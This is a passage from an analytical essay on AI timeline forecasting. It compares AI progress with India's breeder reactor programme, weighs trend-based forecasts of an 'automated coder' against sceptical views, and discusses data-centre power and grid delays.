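Incentives explain only part of the gap between forecasts by AI company staff and by outsiders. Staff see new models before the public does, and people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to take a job at these companies. Academics and superforecasters, who had no product to sell, predicted that AI would reach mathematical milestones later than it did. Moving their dates even later to correct for hype would have made them less accurate.

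### Research compared with construction

When the PFBR's fuel-handling machine failed in 2024, India had no second breeder to work on. An AI company runs many experiments at once and can drop the failures, and if one company fails, another may succeed. Suppose five companies each have an independent 50 per cent chance of reaching some capability by 2030. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent. In reality, companies buy similar chips and train similar models, so a single obstacle could stop all five, and the chance would be between 50 and 97 per cent.

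Trials are also quicker and safer in AI than in reactor development. The FBTR was out of action for two years after a fuel assembly bent in 1987, whereas a computer can check an AI-written program in minutes, with no risk of a sodium fire. AI developers seldom need a regulator's permission to train a model, though a serious accident could change that, just as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl slowed approvals for Indian reactors. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments to intervene has to add the delay to its forecasts.

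Breeders lost their purpose when uranium turned out to be plentiful, and nothing comparable has happened to AI so far. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, the major model providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue. But if cheap specialised AI programs did most office work adequately, companies might see little reason to pay for a more general system.

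The same growth in demand led the largest technology companies to make more than $400 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, and the IEA expected 75 per cent more in 2026. Five companies now spend more than the world invests in oil and gas production. But if spending kept growing by 75 per cent a year, it would reach about $6.6 trillion in 2030, roughly a twentieth of the world's output, so the growth will almost certainly slow before then. The IEA adds that the companies can no longer pay for data centres from their own balance sheets, so the pace depends on investors' expectations. The current boom is therefore a much safer basis for forecasting 2028 than 2040.

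Instruments could date the PFBR's first chain reaction to the day. AI milestones are less precisely defined, and forecasters keep changing them. The AI Futures Project used to forecast a "superhuman coder" and now forecasts an "automated coder", a slightly easier standard. Companies can also announce success under a generous definition, and sceptics can raise the standard after each success, as many did after a computer won at chess. These changes can move a date in either direction, so they justify widening a forecast's range but not shifting its middle.

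### AI that speeds up AI research

Breeders were supposed to multiply by making the plutonium to start others. AI has a similar loop, in which better models help design still better ones. The DAE's projection for 2052 left out the delay before a breeder returns its plutonium. Similarly, until its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project's model left out the time needed to train a new AI system on improved algorithms before they could take effect. Adding that time made very fast progress after automated coding less likely.

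Coding is also only one part of research. If a project spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments, making the coding twenty times faster with AI still leaves the project taking 52.5 per cent as long as before, so it is only 1.9 times as fast. For this kind of reason, Erdil doubts that better software alone can set off a runaway acceleration.

But AI may also get better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill called research taste, so that researchers need fewer of them. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this skill, though only on tasks with checkable answers. Researchers may still have to wait for experiments on problems without such answers.

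### Erdil's case for later dates

Erdil's main objection to short timelines is that he sees no trend implying that AI will automate everything within two or three years. He also warns against extending a trend without explaining what drives it, and gives the example of the late-1990s boom in internet companies, which ended in a crash. Part of the recent growth in AI computing power came from chip makers switching production from other customers to AI companies. They can do that only once, and after that, further growth will depend on new factories.

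He also expects trouble from Moravec's paradox, the observation by roboticist Hans Moravec that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as seeing and moving about. On this view, AI agents will do well on the parts of a job that look difficult but fail on the parts nobody thought to list.

The history of AI also gives reason for caution, since Herbert Simon, the planners of the Fifth Generation project and car companies in 2016 all made confident forecasts that proved wrong. Trend-based forecasters can answer that they have several years of measurements to extend, while Simon had none. But the Fifth Generation project also had a measure, inferences per second, and meeting its target brought it no closer to a computer that could hold a conversation.

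Two of the three forecasters behind the mid-2026 update accept some of the case for delay. Eli Lifland's earlier model put the superhuman coder in December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he allowed for unidentified errors in the model. He now thinks 2030 was closer to the truth, and he still adds time for such errors and for a possible shortage of training data. The current model gives a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. Brendan Halstead found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 per cent. These corrections are far smaller than a factor of 3.6.

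### The case from measured trends

An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than give up using AI to write code. The AI Futures Project's simplest method for dating it starts from the coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals:

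wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in mid-2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Reaching 20 would then take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives spring 2028.

The present uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, but employees may exaggerate. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a wait of about 44 months, to the spring of 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives about 13 months, to the autumn of 2027.

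Even the lowest starting value gives a date far earlier than Erdil's 2045. Reaching 2045 from an uplift of 2 would require a doubling time of more than four years instead of 5 months. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the trend will last, and partly about the milestone. Erdil was forecasting the automation of all remote work, and a company could stop needing programmers well before AI could replace its lawyers or managers.

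Kokotajlo takes some confidence from getting nearly the same date with three methods, which used the uplift, METR's time horizons and the revenue of the leading AI company. But the three are not very independent, because they all extend the recent growth of the same few companies' models and would all fail if that growth slowed. The group also concedes that its members may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views.

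The trend forecasters' record since 2025 gives them a better argument. By mid-2026 AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, depending on the measure, which is a stretch factor of 1.1 to 1.4, compared with 3.6 for the PFBR. Their dates have also moved in both directions. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The expected wait therefore fell from nearly four years to a little over two, while the PFBR's had hardly changed in fifteen years.

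A pace of 70 to 90 per cent may still overstate the scenario's accuracy. Benchmarks, revenue and coding speed could measure only the easier part of the work, as the 2014 figure of 97.6 per cent progress on the PFBR did. The grading has also changed, because the mid-2026 comparison dropped some predictions whose dates had passed, though the AI Futures Project had separately graded its 2025 predictions in February 2026. After its prediction about public attention to AI missed by more than any other, the group also wondered whether it should have measured that attention differently.

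Halstead responds to the worry about hidden obstacles by arguing that AI's unreliable judgement has already held down the uplift, so the measured trend should include its effect. He adds that this argument holds only if judgement improves as quickly as technical skill. If it improves more slowly, it will eventually become the main constraint, and the trend will slow.

### Choosing the reference class

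Someone can pick the comparison that supports the date they want for AI's arrival, such as the PFBR for 2062 or solar power for 2029. Forecasters call this reference class tennis. The encyclopedia article *Reference class forecasting* gives the example of a person estimating how long a psychology textbook will take to write, who could average the times for all books, all textbooks or only psychology textbooks. The method doesn't specify how narrow the class should be.

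Calling one side of the AI dispute the outside view doesn't help much. Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* argues that the term first meant forecasting from a reference class and has since spread to many unrelated methods, which benefit from the credibility that research gave the original. Ajeya Cotra's timeline model appears on both the essay's outside-view list and its inside-view list. Kokotajlo wants people to name the method they are using. Defenders of the term reply that most of those methods still reason statistically from past cases, so a stricter definition would be enough. Epoch AI uses the distinction loosely in its review, applying "inside view" only to models with more detailed data on computing power and algorithms.

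A better response to the objection is to test each class on forecasts whose dates have already passed. In August 2021, forecasters expected AI to reach about 50 per cent on the MATH benchmark in 46 months. Multiplying that by the PFBR's factor of 3.6 gives 2035, and multiplying it by solar's factor of 0.3 gives October 2022. AI reached that score in June 2022, four months before the solar date. In 2016, the forecast for robots folding laundry was about six years. Solar's factor gives 2018, which was far too early, while the PFBR's gives about 2038, which could still be right.

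This test uses only two cases, and anyone choosing cases in 2026 already knows how they turned out. It still suggests that using a single reference class for "AI" is a mistake. A forecaster can split the prediction into parts, such as training a model, building a data centre and getting a hospital to use the model, and choose a reference class for each based on what is likely to delay it.

### Data centres, grids and chip plants

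Data centres are the part of AI most like India's reactors, because they are large construction projects that need land, permits and heavy electrical equipment. The IEA's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, double the current level. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) notes that this figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, so it is conditional in the same way as the agency's solar projections. The agency also counted 93 large "AI factories", data centres designed for AI, that will together need about 50 GW. That is an average of about 540 MW each, slightly more than the PFBR would supply at full power.

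The buildings go up quickly. The capacity of AI factories more than tripled in 18 months, according to the IEA's April report. The delay comes from the grid. According to the November report, as summarised in O'Sullivan's *Data centers and AI* (2026), a data centre takes two or three years to build and a high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long. If work on both starts together, the finished building waits two or three years for power, so a developer who planned only for the building faces a stretch factor of about 2.

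More than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting in connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. This total includes wind and solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so it is a poor measure of how much AI capacity is waiting. Up to 1,600 GW could connect in the near term if grid companies used their existing lines better and accepted more flexible connections, but regulators in many countries would have to change their rules.

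Developers will also never build some of the data centres they have planned. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reports from the November *Outlook* that in some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would together need more power than present peak demand. Green hydrogen developers announced far more plants than they opened, and a forecaster who counts every announced data centre would likewise overestimate how many will open. The IEA did not make this error. Its projection has stayed close to the one it made in 2025, and data centres' electricity use grew 17 per cent that year, as it had expected.

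The IEA may still be too cautious about AI. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent in 2025, but the agency's April report projects only a tripling by 2030, or about 25 per cent a year. Its solar projections repeatedly assumed that growth was about to level off, and it didn't. For AI, the agency can cite physical shortages as a reason to expect slower growth. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025, and the agency expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

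Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, calls power grids, not chips, the real bottleneck, but the memory shortage suggests that chips could also delay some projects. An advanced chip plant resembles a breeder reactor more than a data centre does, because it is complicated, expensive and dependent on a few specialised suppliers. But chip makers build such plants repeatedly, so they can apply what they learn far sooner than India's breeder engineers could.

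Some American developers have tried to avoid the grid by burning gas on site. The IEA estimates that they must install 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre needs, so that the supply stays reliable as the load varies. About a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building by April. The agency expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, compared with 120 GW of new capacity, so most developers will still have to wait for the grid.

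### Whether a building delay becomes a capability delay

A late reactor produces no electricity, but a company whose new data centre is late can keep using its old ones and improve its methods in the meantime. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year through better software and chips. Suppose, for illustration, that half of AI progress comes from better methods and half from more computing power. If computing power stopped growing for two years, AI would make only one year's progress, so the capability would arrive a year late. The delay would be longer if, as is likely, researchers need more computing power to discover better methods.

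A company short of power can also choose what to cut. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter, quotes the IEA as saying that running models for users (inference) now takes more energy than training them. A company could therefore limit its customers' use and keep training, which would delay the spread of AI more than it would delay the first demonstration of a capability. But payments from customers fund the training, and AI agents doing research also use inference. The IEA estimates that such agents use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. A power shortage would thus slow AI's contribution to AI research, the part of the case for short timelines that has no close parallel in other technologies.

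In medicine, the capability is more separate from its use. An AI system might design a promising drug in a day, but a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years. Regulators can delay the use of a program that reads scans without making it less accurate. Hospitals hired more radiologists while such programs improved. A forecast of when AI will match doctors at diagnosis could be right even if a forecast of when it will replace them is wrong by decades.

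Robotics advances slowly for physical as well as legal reasons. Engineers have to build robots, repair them and make them safe near people, and a robot can practise a task a million times in an afternoon only in simulation. Whether this affects an AI timeline depends on what is being forecast. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 is for machines that can do every task, including wiring a house, so slow progress in robotics would push that date back. Slow robotics would not directly delay an automated coder, but it could slow the progress that follows, which Lifland expects to be faster partly on the assumption that AI will automate hardware production.
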